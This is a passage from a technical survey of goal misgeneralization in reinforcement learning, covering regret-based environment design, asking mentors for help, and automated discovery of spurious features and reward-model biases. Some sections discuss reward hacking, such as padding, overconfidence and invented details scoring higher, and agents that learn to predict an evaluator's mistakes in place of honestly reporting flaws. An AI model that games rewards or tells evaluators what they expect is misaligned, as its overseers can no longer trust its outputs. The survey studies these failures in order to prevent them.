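The test used too many levels for chance differences between them to explain the gaps, although Armstrong and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin behind it, while the agent with the chosen reward turned back to get the coin. That agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The results combine levels where it died with levels where it passed the coin by, so it is unclear how many of these misses were due to a lack of skill.

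Armstrong and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is solvable, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from one game. ACE is proprietary, and they describe its inputs and outputs but not how it finds the candidates, so other researchers cannot check whether it would find the right ones elsewhere. The 50 levels with moved coins had no reward labels, but somebody had decided to move the coin, which gave the algorithm information that the original training lacked. If the agent had explored 50 more ordinary levels, the images would have given the algorithm no basis for separating the two rewards.

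The human's choice was also easy, because a picture of the agent touching a coin looks different from a picture of it standing at a wall. But for a scheduling assistant, two candidate goals might produce calendars that look equally reasonable. A person could still compare them, but would probably need more than one picture of each.

### Asking a mentor

Before deploying an agent, developers sometimes can't create or collect any situations that would separate the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that other assumptions are then necessary, and point to research on agents that ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on the usual levels and a second, which stood in for a human mentor, on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the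 mentor chose its next action.

At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability. The researchers set the threshold for asking based on how sure the agent had been in the original levels. They tried five measures of uncertainty, and with each one the agent collected more coins than it did when it never asked. But the agent was confident in running right until the right wall stopped it, so it asked mostly there, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

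The team next used an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an observation is compared with those from training. They applied it either to the raw image or to the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, especially with the internal representation. But an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as this best version, and significantly better than the agents that asked when uncertain. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, while the coin was still ahead.

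To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies to decide when to ask, training them directly on levels with moved coins. Both did far better than every other method. The policy that saw the raw image asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4 percent when it was not. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

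Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, since a policy might not use all the information in its internal state. Langosco and colleagues also found that the coin had some influence on their agent. If the conclusion is right, it has consequences beyond requests for help, because any method that looks for the intended goal inside a trained agent will fail if training gave the agent no reason to represent that goal.

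Theoretical results on asking for help are more encouraging. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks whenever a situation is unlike its experience. Under standard assumptions, it performs nearly as well as its mentor and needs less help over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible. However, the agent has to recognize unfamiliar situations accurately, which is difficult when a coin in an unusual place changes only a few pixels and new scenery irrelevant to the goal can change the whole image.

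*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested the approach more widely, comparing 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 simulated environments, with more than 2,600 trained policies. Agents could also take back control from the expert, and each request carried a penalty. No method was consistently best, and all performed well below a policy trained with access to the expert and the test conditions.

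Choosing between these policies in advance is difficult because the agent has no access to the expert during training. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test, using the trained agent as the expert and a weaker copy, trained on only a few tasks, as the agent that needs help. This simulation predicted test performance well enough to be useful. But the weaker copy fails because it lacks skill, so a policy that learns when to help it may not step in when a skilled agent is confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

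## Can training search for the situations that separate the two goals?

Training can search for situations that separate the two goals if the level generator can produce them and the reward is correct in them. An algorithm looks for levels in which the agent earns much less reward than it could have, and trains the agent on those levels more often. Nobody has to identify the proxy goal first, because an agent that pursues it earns less than it could wherever the two goals conflict. In simple mazes, this often worked even when the levels that separated the goals were too rare for ordinary training to learn from. But the algorithm has to estimate how much the agent could have earned, which is hard in more complex tasks. And if no available situation separates the goals, training reward alone cannot rule out the wrong one.

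### Regret and distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" was a proxy goal. Their method relies on regret, which is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn in a level and what the agent earns. If $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, its regret is

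$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A reward counts slightly less the longer the mouse takes to reach it, so a mouse 31 steps from the cheese can earn at most $0.999^{30}$, or about 0.97. If the mouse goes to an empty corner and stays there, it earns nothing and has a regret of 0.97. If walls block every route to the cheese, the mouse's regret is 0 whatever it does.

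A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal $\tilde{R}$ is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a regret above $C$:

$$G^R(\tilde{\pi};\theta) > C \quad \text{for some } \tilde{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta).$$

Some agents with the proxy goal may still do well in a distinguishing level, for example by running into the cheese on the way to the corner.

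The danger arises when distinguishing levels are rare in training but common in deployment. Let $\alpha$ be their share of training levels and $\beta$ their share of deployment levels. In the original CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was zero.

### Why ordinary training can miss rare levels

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum, and $\varepsilon$ stands for this slack. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the proxy goal counts as near-optimal in training but does badly in deployment:

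$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon, \qquad V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

Here $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$ are the two mixes of levels.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 training levels is distinguishing, compared with 95 percent of deployment levels. The best policy earns 0.9 in every level. A corner-seeking policy earns 0.9 when the cheese is in the corner and nothing otherwise.

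| | Best policy | Corner-seeking policy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 0.8991 | 0.0009 |
| Deployment | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.855 |

If training stops within 0.01 of the maximum, it may stop at the corner-seeking policy. With $C = 0.8$, the theorem guarantees a deployment shortfall of more than 0.76, and the actual shortfall is 0.855.

The proof is simple. The corner-seeking policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If it loses only $r$ in each distinguishing level, its average loss is $\alpha r$. Training can therefore fail to correct a proxy goal that leads to only a small loss in each distinguishing level, even when such levels are fairly common. With a loss of 0.1 per distinguishing level and a slack of 0.01, up to 10 percent of the training levels could be distinguishing.

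The theorem shows only that ordinary training can end with the wrong goal. It doesn't predict how often this happens, because it makes no assumption about which near-optimal policy training tends to find.

### Minimizing the largest regret

Minimax regret training replaces the average with the worst case. It looks for the policy whose largest regret, over the set $\Theta$ of all levels the generator can produce, is as small as possible:

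$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} G^R(\pi;\theta).$$

The corner-seeking policy in the example has a regret of 0.9 in some levels, however rare they are. If the agent can see the whole maze, the lowest possible value of the largest regret is 0, because a single policy can act optimally in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore satisfies

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \le \max_{\theta \in \Theta} G^R(\pi;\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

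Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem is that the policy's average reward at deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever share $\alpha$ of the deployment levels is distinguishing, as long as all of those levels belong to $\Theta$. They also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every mix of levels must be a near-optimal minimax-regret policy.

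The proof is short because the objective already requires good performance in every level. The hard part is finding the levels where the agent does worst. If the highest regret the search finds is at most $\eta$ below the true maximum, the bound weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$. In the example, a search that never found a level with misplaced cheese could underestimate the maximum regret by 0.9, which would leave almost no guarantee.

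The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels have a prize worth 1 behind one of two identical doors, and the agent may open only one. No policy can keep its largest regret in these levels below 0.5. Once regret in the cheese levels is below 0.5, reducing it further doesn't improve the minimax regret objective, even though a better policy would have no regret there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective so that the policy keeps improving on the other levels.

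Regret also doesn't measure harm. Suppose the best possible agent would raise the value of some situation from 50 to 100. An agent with a regret of 10 would raise it to 90, which is still a large benefit. But if the value would have been 95 without any agent, the same regret leaves people worse off than if they hadn't deployed it. A search for high regret treats these two cases alike. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* therefore measures harm relative to the value people would have had without the agent.

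### How the search finds these levels

Methods in which an algorithm chooses the training levels are known as unsupervised environment design. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. One, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a collection of 4,096 levels and alternates between two steps:

1. It generates new levels, runs the agent in them to estimate its regret, and keeps those with the highest estimates.
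2. It trains the agent on levels from the collection and updates their estimates.

The other method, ACCEL, also randomly changes training levels and keeps the changed versions in which the agent's regret is high.

Suppose the mouse has learned to run to the corner. In most new levels it finds the cheese there, so its regret is low and the algorithm discards them. When a level has the cheese elsewhere, the mouse gets no reward and its regret is high, so the algorithm keeps the level and trains the mouse on it repeatedly. This works even if nobody has identified the corner as the problem. Once the mouse learns to get the cheese in that level, its regret falls and other levels take its place.

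Searching for low reward would work less well, because an agent also earns nothing in an impossible level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the mazes in the collection in most runs, compared with 18 percent of the mazes generated with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

Calculating regret requires the best possible reward in each level. The researchers compared two ways of getting it. The first used the highest reward any version of the agent had earned in that level during training. The second calculated it exactly, using a separate program that found the shortest route to the cheese. In mazes with keys and chests, the program checked 21,600 possible orders for collecting them.

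### Results in three mazes

The experiments used three kinds of maze, each on a 13-by-13 grid. The share of generated levels that distinguished the two goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and 100 percent. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training on randomly generated levels began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Maze | Proxy goal | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by ordinary training |
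|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys for their own sake | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

At lower shares, the agents still did well in the usual levels, and in distinguishing levels they competently reached the corner or the dish. They therefore failed because they had learned the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. Randomizing 2 percent of levels helped greatly in CoinRun, but it would not have been enough for two of these mazes.

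Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. With the cheese in the corner, every version succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret did best, generalizing well in all three mazes at every share above zero. At a share of 1 in 100,000, it would have generated only about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million in a cheese maze, assuming each of its 256 parallel simulations used a new level. It could make more by copying these levels and changing the walls or the mouse's starting position.

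Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps. When 0.1 percent of levels distinguished the two goals, the agent gradually learned the intended one, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training reduces the slack. But at lower percentages, it still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

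In the dish maze, the search also proved able to work despite a strong bias towards the proxy. The mouse received the dish's position in six input layers but the cheese's in only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. With one layer for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust. Adding layers for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The mouse's regret depends on whether it gets the cheese, whatever its reason for going to the dish.

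Regret-based training still failed in several cases. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust version overall, and all the methods tended to do worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. The researchers also tested one agent from each cheese-in-the-corner set-up on 122 cheese positions in the same maze. Even some agents that did well overall failed to get the cheese in certain positions.

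The clearest failure was in the keys-and-chests maze, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The levels that separate the two goals had only three chests, so the agent rarely opened many by chance. The highest reward it had earned was therefore a poor estimate of the highest possible, and the algorithm failed to select these levels. ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have made this worse, because it could produce more levels that don't separate the goals.

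### What the generator can vary

None of these methods could help when the generator never produced a distinguishing level and the edits could not create one. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL filled its collection with distinguishing levels under either way of calculating regret, even when the original generator produced none.

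This result is encouraging, but whoever wrote the edits already knew part of what separates the two goals. In the keys-and-chests maze, the change that separates them is the balance of keys and chests, and the new edit chose at random between levels with many chests and few keys and levels with many keys and few chests.

A more realistic designer might build a generator with a hundred adjustable settings, including the coin's position, without suspecting that any of them mattered. The search could then find the important setting itself, which is an advantage over methods that require people to name it. The search might also have solved Shah and colleagues' problem with the agent that kept collecting shields, if the generator had varied episode length. But it would not help with their scheduling assistant unless the simulator could produce something like a pandemic.

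Another problem with a large generator is that useful levels may be extremely rare. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can reach its destination without opening the door, so it learns to use the key in only a few. Methods that pick from randomly generated levels work in small mazes but fail in larger ones.

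Their alternative trains a level generator that builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. The generator gets feedback throughout the run instead of one score at the end, so it can more easily learn which choices made the level hard. This method did about as well as existing methods or better in small mazes, and substantially better in large ones. The experiments tested whether agents could solve difficult levels, but not whether they had learned the right goal.

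### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best policy

A program that solves every level exactly is rarely available outside simple games. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that calculating regret requires the optimal policy, so practical methods use substitutes. Many of these substitutes only work if the agent sometimes succeeds, and an agent with the wrong goal may not.

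One way to estimate regret in a level is to use the highest reward the agent has earned there. If the mouse never gets the cheese, that reward is zero and so is the estimated regret. The method probably worked in the cheese mazes because a mouse that is still learning sometimes runs into the cheese by accident.

*Dreaming in Code* uses another substitute, learnability. Mead and colleagues give its formula as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in the level. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent always runs past the coin, $p$ is zero and the level gets the lowest possible score, even though it is the level the agent needs to train on.

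Mead and colleagues propose an estimate that relies less on success. It compares the highest reward the agent predicts at any point in a run with the reward it then receives. This could be well suited to goal misgeneralization. If a CoinRun agent's critic predicts a reward at the right wall, a level where the agent reaches the wall and receives nothing should score high. But to avoid impossible levels, the method also scores any level the agent has never solved as zero, so it would discard this one unless the agent sometimes got the coin.

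Another way to estimate regret is to compare the score of the agent being trained with that of a second agent, as PAIRED (2020) does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which PAIRED's level generator applied stronger forces to the agent being trained and made the task easier for the second agent. The gap between their scores grew, but it no longer measured how much the agent being trained could improve. Even without such manipulation, the comparison could fail if both agents had learned to run to the corner. Both would miss cheese placed elsewhere, so the estimated regret would be zero.

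### From mazes to language models

For a language-model agent, a level might be a codebase, a conversation or a simulated workplace. Researchers have adapted parts of this approach to language models, mainly to make them more capable or robust. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), one model writes prompts and another responds. The method selects prompts with high estimated regret and generates variations of them, much as ACCEL edits mazes.

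*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead adjusts how often training uses each of several existing data sources. It improved results on the worst source with little extra computation. Despite its name, it is closer to group DRO than to ACCEL because it cannot produce situations missing from all the sources.

*GenEnv* (2025) creates new tasks using a simulator that learns alongside the agent. It rewards the simulator for tasks on which the agent's success rate is close to a chosen target. Unless that target is near zero, a task that a misdirected agent always fails would score poorly, as it would with learnability.

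Writing environments as code allows more variation than adjusting a fixed list of settings. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, 2026) uses language models to write both environments and policies as Python programs, in a game where the environments expose the policies' weaknesses. Such a system could in principle move the coin even if no one had made its position adjustable. However, it would still have to generate that change, and a model trained on many platform games might also put the reward at the end. Sygkounas tested the system on simulated driving, mazes and geometric navigation, which are much simpler than most work that people give to language models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists other sources of new environments, including live applications and learned models of the world.

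An automated auditor can invent situations too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used one to check whether fixes for problems such as deception carried over to new scenarios that the auditor made up, but its instructions targeted a kind of failure the researchers had already identified. Regret could guide a more open search if developers could estimate how well the model should have done.

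Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare situations. That is plausible, but their theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the situations the adversary finds, and a more capable adversary does not ensure this.

### When training cannot separate the goals

If no available training level distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended goal, an agent that pursues the proxy goal has zero regret in every level. It therefore satisfies the minimax regret criterion as well as an agent with the intended goal does.

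As the lemma by Friedl and colleagues shows, every training method that accepts any agent that is optimal in training has this weakness. The lemma applies when the training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde{U}$, meaning that both have the same optimal policies under every available training distribution $\sigma$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

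The ambiguity is dangerous if, under some other distribution, every policy optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$. Developers then need something besides reward, such as advice from a mentor, to favour the intended goal.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and all the labels are right. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers until the agent is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

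If the developers search for such code and add it to the training data, but the engineer also labels the new examples, the reward will favour the wrong goal. An agent that correctly reported the hidden flaw would earn nothing, while one that predicted the engineer's mistake would earn the full reward. The honest agent would have high regret, so a regret-based search would select these examples more often, and training on them would make the agent stop reporting such flaws honestly.

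If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, Friedl and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, every agent that is optimal under all changes in the environment will predict the evaluator's judgement. Finding a situation that separates the goals therefore helps only if someone can tell which behaviour is right in it, perhaps by running the code or by giving the engineer better tools.

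When the reward is consistent with more than one goal, the agent's earlier training can influence which one it learns. Brown and Young trained maze agents to pursue one object and then another. The agents often remained attracted to features of the first object, even when the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value that feature more strongly and the second object's other features less. This could be a problem for a search that finds distinguishing levels late in training, although the second stage of these experiments did not penalize agents for pursuing the first object.

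Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences in new mazes from its training history. A designer could use such predictions to detect a wrong goal before the agent meets a situation that reveals it. But the model represents each object by its colour and shape, so the designer has to know which features to include.

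## Can an unnamed feature be discovered, so that people can name it?

Automated tools can discover some misleading features that nobody has named, and developers can then apply the remedies for named features. The tools propose many candidates and test each one on data or on a trained model. Most of the biases they have found in reward models were already familiar, but a few were new. Discovering a wrong goal is harder. In simple mazes, researchers can predict an agent's preferences from its training history, but only in terms of features they have listed. Human teams and AI agents have found goals that researchers planted in language models, but goals that arise by accident may leave fewer traces.

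### Writing each suspicion as a program

*UNMASK*, a method from August 2026, uses a language model to come up with possible spurious features in text. The language model writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for example whether a sentence contains the word "never". The method has three main stages:

1. In the discovery stage, the language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. A second language model checks that each program matches its description.
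2. In the validation stage, the programs run on all the sampled examples. A pattern survives if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for this purpose.
3. In the causal check, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If this changes the classifier's predictions, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

The validation stage uses an odds ratio to measure the link between a pattern and a label. In MultiNLI, the odds ratio between "never" and contradiction is 2.86. At that ratio, if a third of the examples without "never" were contradictions, about 59 percent of the examples with it would be.

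But a pattern in the data may have no effect on a particular classifier. The causal check therefore compares the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$ before and after each edit:

$$\Delta p = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average of $\Delta p$ is clearly negative. On MultiNLI, the first two stages produced ten patterns, including negation words and words shared by both sentences, which researchers already knew to be misleading. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, which was pretrained more extensively, relied on six. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither classifier relied on it.

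The check also helps to separate spurious features from core ones, which statistics on the training data cannot do. In two sentiment datasets, the first stages found words that strongly predicted the label. Removing these words while preserving the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions, so the method reported no spurious features. This distinction depends on information about the task in the language model that makes the edits. In a manual audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label.

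The patterns can then define groups for retraining the last layer. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, six of the ten patterns involved demographic identities and together covered six of the eight identities that people had labelled. None covered "male" or "female", but three other patterns, such as frequent use of "you", had no counterpart among the labels. Retraining BERT's last layer with the discovered groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1 percent with hand-labelled groups.

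*UNMASK* would struggle to find a feature that correlates completely with a label, though. Suppose that every text with one label contains the same phrase and no other text does. An optional filter would discard the phrase, because a pattern that covers nearly all the examples of a label may be part of the label's definition. Even without this filter, the phrase would fail a screening test that comes before the edits, because that test uses examples where the pattern is present but the label is different, and here there are none. The method also cannot find features that are hard to express as a simple program, such as topic or writing style.

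### What it found in a reward-model benchmark

The first two stages of *UNMASK* also work on human preferences. The method ran separately on each of the six parts of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models in which each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. It was given no list of known biases.

In the part that tests whether responses stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. Length also predicted preferences in a part designed to contain ties, with an odds ratio of 2.0. Markdown headings mattered for factual questions, and a teacherly opening for maths. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates survived.

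Nearly all of this was already known, since researchers had documented that reward models favour length, formatting and certain kinds of refusal. Finding these biases again is still a useful test, because a method that missed them would be unlikely to find new ones. However, the experiment had no reward model, so the causal check did not run. The patterns describe the benchmark's data, and some may not be spurious. For example, refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

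### Asking why one response scored higher

A reward model scores responses without explaining the scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain them. Given two responses, this explainer describes behaviours, such as restating the user's situation, that may have led the reward model to score one higher.

He and colleagues first trained the explainer on explanations written by GPT-4o. To test each behaviour it suggested, they had another language model add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. Explanations that passed both tests became good examples for further training, and the rest became bad examples. For one reward model, this further training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32 to 48 percent, compared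 with 36 percent for GPT-4o.

To look for biases, the team applied the explainer to 50 pairs of responses scored by a model called RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and combining the explanations, they identified six behaviours that could raise the reward without improving the answer:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished or technical language
- restating the user's context
- adding related topics that the user had not asked about
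- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

Most of these are close to familiar biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) had found that good reward models still favoured length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Padding and decisive wording match length and overconfidence, and restating the user's context resembles sycophancy. Adding related topics and precise statements of uncertainty seem less familiar. The explainer also had some help from its training data, which included two datasets of known tricks for getting undeserved reward. Someone still has to judge whether a behaviour is a bias, because a statement of uncertainty, for example, is helpful if accurate but misleading if made up.

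He and colleagues then corrected the reward models. They took pairs in which people preferred one response, added one of the biases to the other, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the first. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy (%) on two tests of resistance to misleading features.

| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
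|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced at least 60 percent of each improvement. Naming the biases made more difference on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models, but little difference for Skywork, which started with the highest scores. On a test of general ability, all three models changed by less than two points after the correction, with RM-Mistral-7B falling from 63.5 to 62.2 percent.

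### A bias that nobody expected

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) made the clearest new discovery, using a different kind of search. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, they had a language model propose features, kept the most promising and asked for variations on them. They did not tell the model that they were looking for biases, so that it would not just list the ones it had read about.

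To test a feature $A$, they rewrote responses to the same prompt $x$ with and without it and measured the average difference in reward:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - R(x, y_{\text{without } A})\big].$$

A feature counted as a bias if this difference was positive but a strong language model judge usually preferred the version without the feature. This comparison matters because a reward model should favour some features, such as correct answers.

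The researchers ran the search on a leading reward model from Skywork with 20 topics of conversation. It produced 17 candidate biases, and ten of them held up on new prompts. The researchers were most surprised that, for many prompts, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with extra spaces between the words. The search might have missed this bias if one sampled response had not contained a typing error. That error led the language model to generate the hypothesis that spelling mistakes might raise the reward. They did not, and repeated words scored even lower, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward.

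In another case, the researchers followed up one of the search's results by hand. The reward model favoured invented details in answers about events that never happened. This supported earlier evidence that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

By May 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) already listed redundant spacing and invented details among the documented biases of reward models, so other developers can now test for them by name. But the search relied on a judge that did not share the reward model's bias toward extra spaces, and a designer may not have such a judge. If the judge and the reward model had the same bias, the method would treat it as a legitimate preference.

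### Unnamed features in images

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected associations in models that find images matching a text query. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model turns the captions into a list of objects and attributes. The method then compares how often each item appears in the top results and in the whole collection. In a collection of faces, one model disproportionately returned smiling people for the query "good".

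The captions can be inaccurate, but this does not reverse the direction of a bias, on average. Suppose that the captioning model mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that do not. Parent and colleagues show that

$$\text{expected observed difference} = (\alpha - \beta) \times \text{true difference}.$$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12. This assumes that the captioning model makes errors at the same rate in the top results as elsewhere. A feature that the model never mentions has $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and goes undetected, so "unanticipated" here means unanticipated by the user, not by the captioning model.

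People can also discover unnamed features by examining a model's mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 55,911 questions about images, of which GPT-4o had answered 11,225 incorrectly. They asked GPT-4o which errors might be due to a spurious correlation, and it picked 1,717. People reviewed these and accepted 194. For example, a model might say that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

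The team then generated ten images with each suspected feature and ten without it. They kept a correlation only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The remaining 124 correlations make up the SpuriVerse benchmark. Like OODSelect, SpuriVerse starts from models' results on test examples, but it also names each suspected feature and tests it with new images.

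On the 124 original questions, the highest score among 15 models was 37.9 percent, slightly below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing. The two models that reached this score answered 73 and 78 percent of ordinary questions from the same sources correctly. The team selected questions with a tempting wrong answer, which makes scores below chance less surprising. GPT-4o got only 15 percent right, but the team had started building the benchmark from GPT-4o's mistakes.

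These models are now old, and a newer one has scored higher on a related benchmark. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.8 percent on MM-SpuBench, and 88.7 percent after training to remove spurious correlations. But MM-SpuBench asks models to choose the feature that best identifies an object, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

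Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on some spurious correlations helps with others. They trained two models on generated images for most of the correlations and tested the models on the rest. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Training | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
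| Images with spurious features | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Mixture with ordinary images | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The large gains on unseen correlations suggest that a model can learn something from named features that also helps with unnamed ones. Yang and colleagues think the models learned to use the whole scene. But in the training images, the most obvious answer was usually wrong, so the models may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers. That would be a new shortcut, and it would explain why they did worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

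### Predicting an agent's goals from its training

Researchers who study agents need to discover what those agents will pursue in new situations. Brown and Young's maze experiments are the most systematic attempt to predict this. They trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, in one or two stages, sometimes with another object in the maze as a distraction. They then placed two objects in a maze and counted how often the agent reached each one first in 100 attempts. The 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals, made 276 pairs.

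To test whether these choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The probability of choosing object $A$ over $B$ should then be

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

They estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, then predicted which object was more popular in each remaining pair. For the 108 agents trained without distractions, the predictions were 89.73 percent accurate. That accuracy would have been impossible if the agents often had circular preferences, such as preferring a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross.

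The next step was to predict the preferences from the training history alone. In Brown and Young's model, the value of an object is $V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$. The vector $\phi$ lists the object's colour and shape, $w$ contains ten numbers that change during training, and the matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn each feature. Training on a goal $\phi_g$ without distractions raises its value to a fixed target $1/\tau$:

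$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - V(\phi_g)}{\|S^{\top}\phi_g\|^2}\, S^{\top}\phi_g.$$

Suppose shape has a salience of 2, colour has a salience of 1, all values start at zero, and the target is 5. The table shows the resulting values.

| Object | Trained on red cross | Trained on red ring | Trained on red cross, then red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
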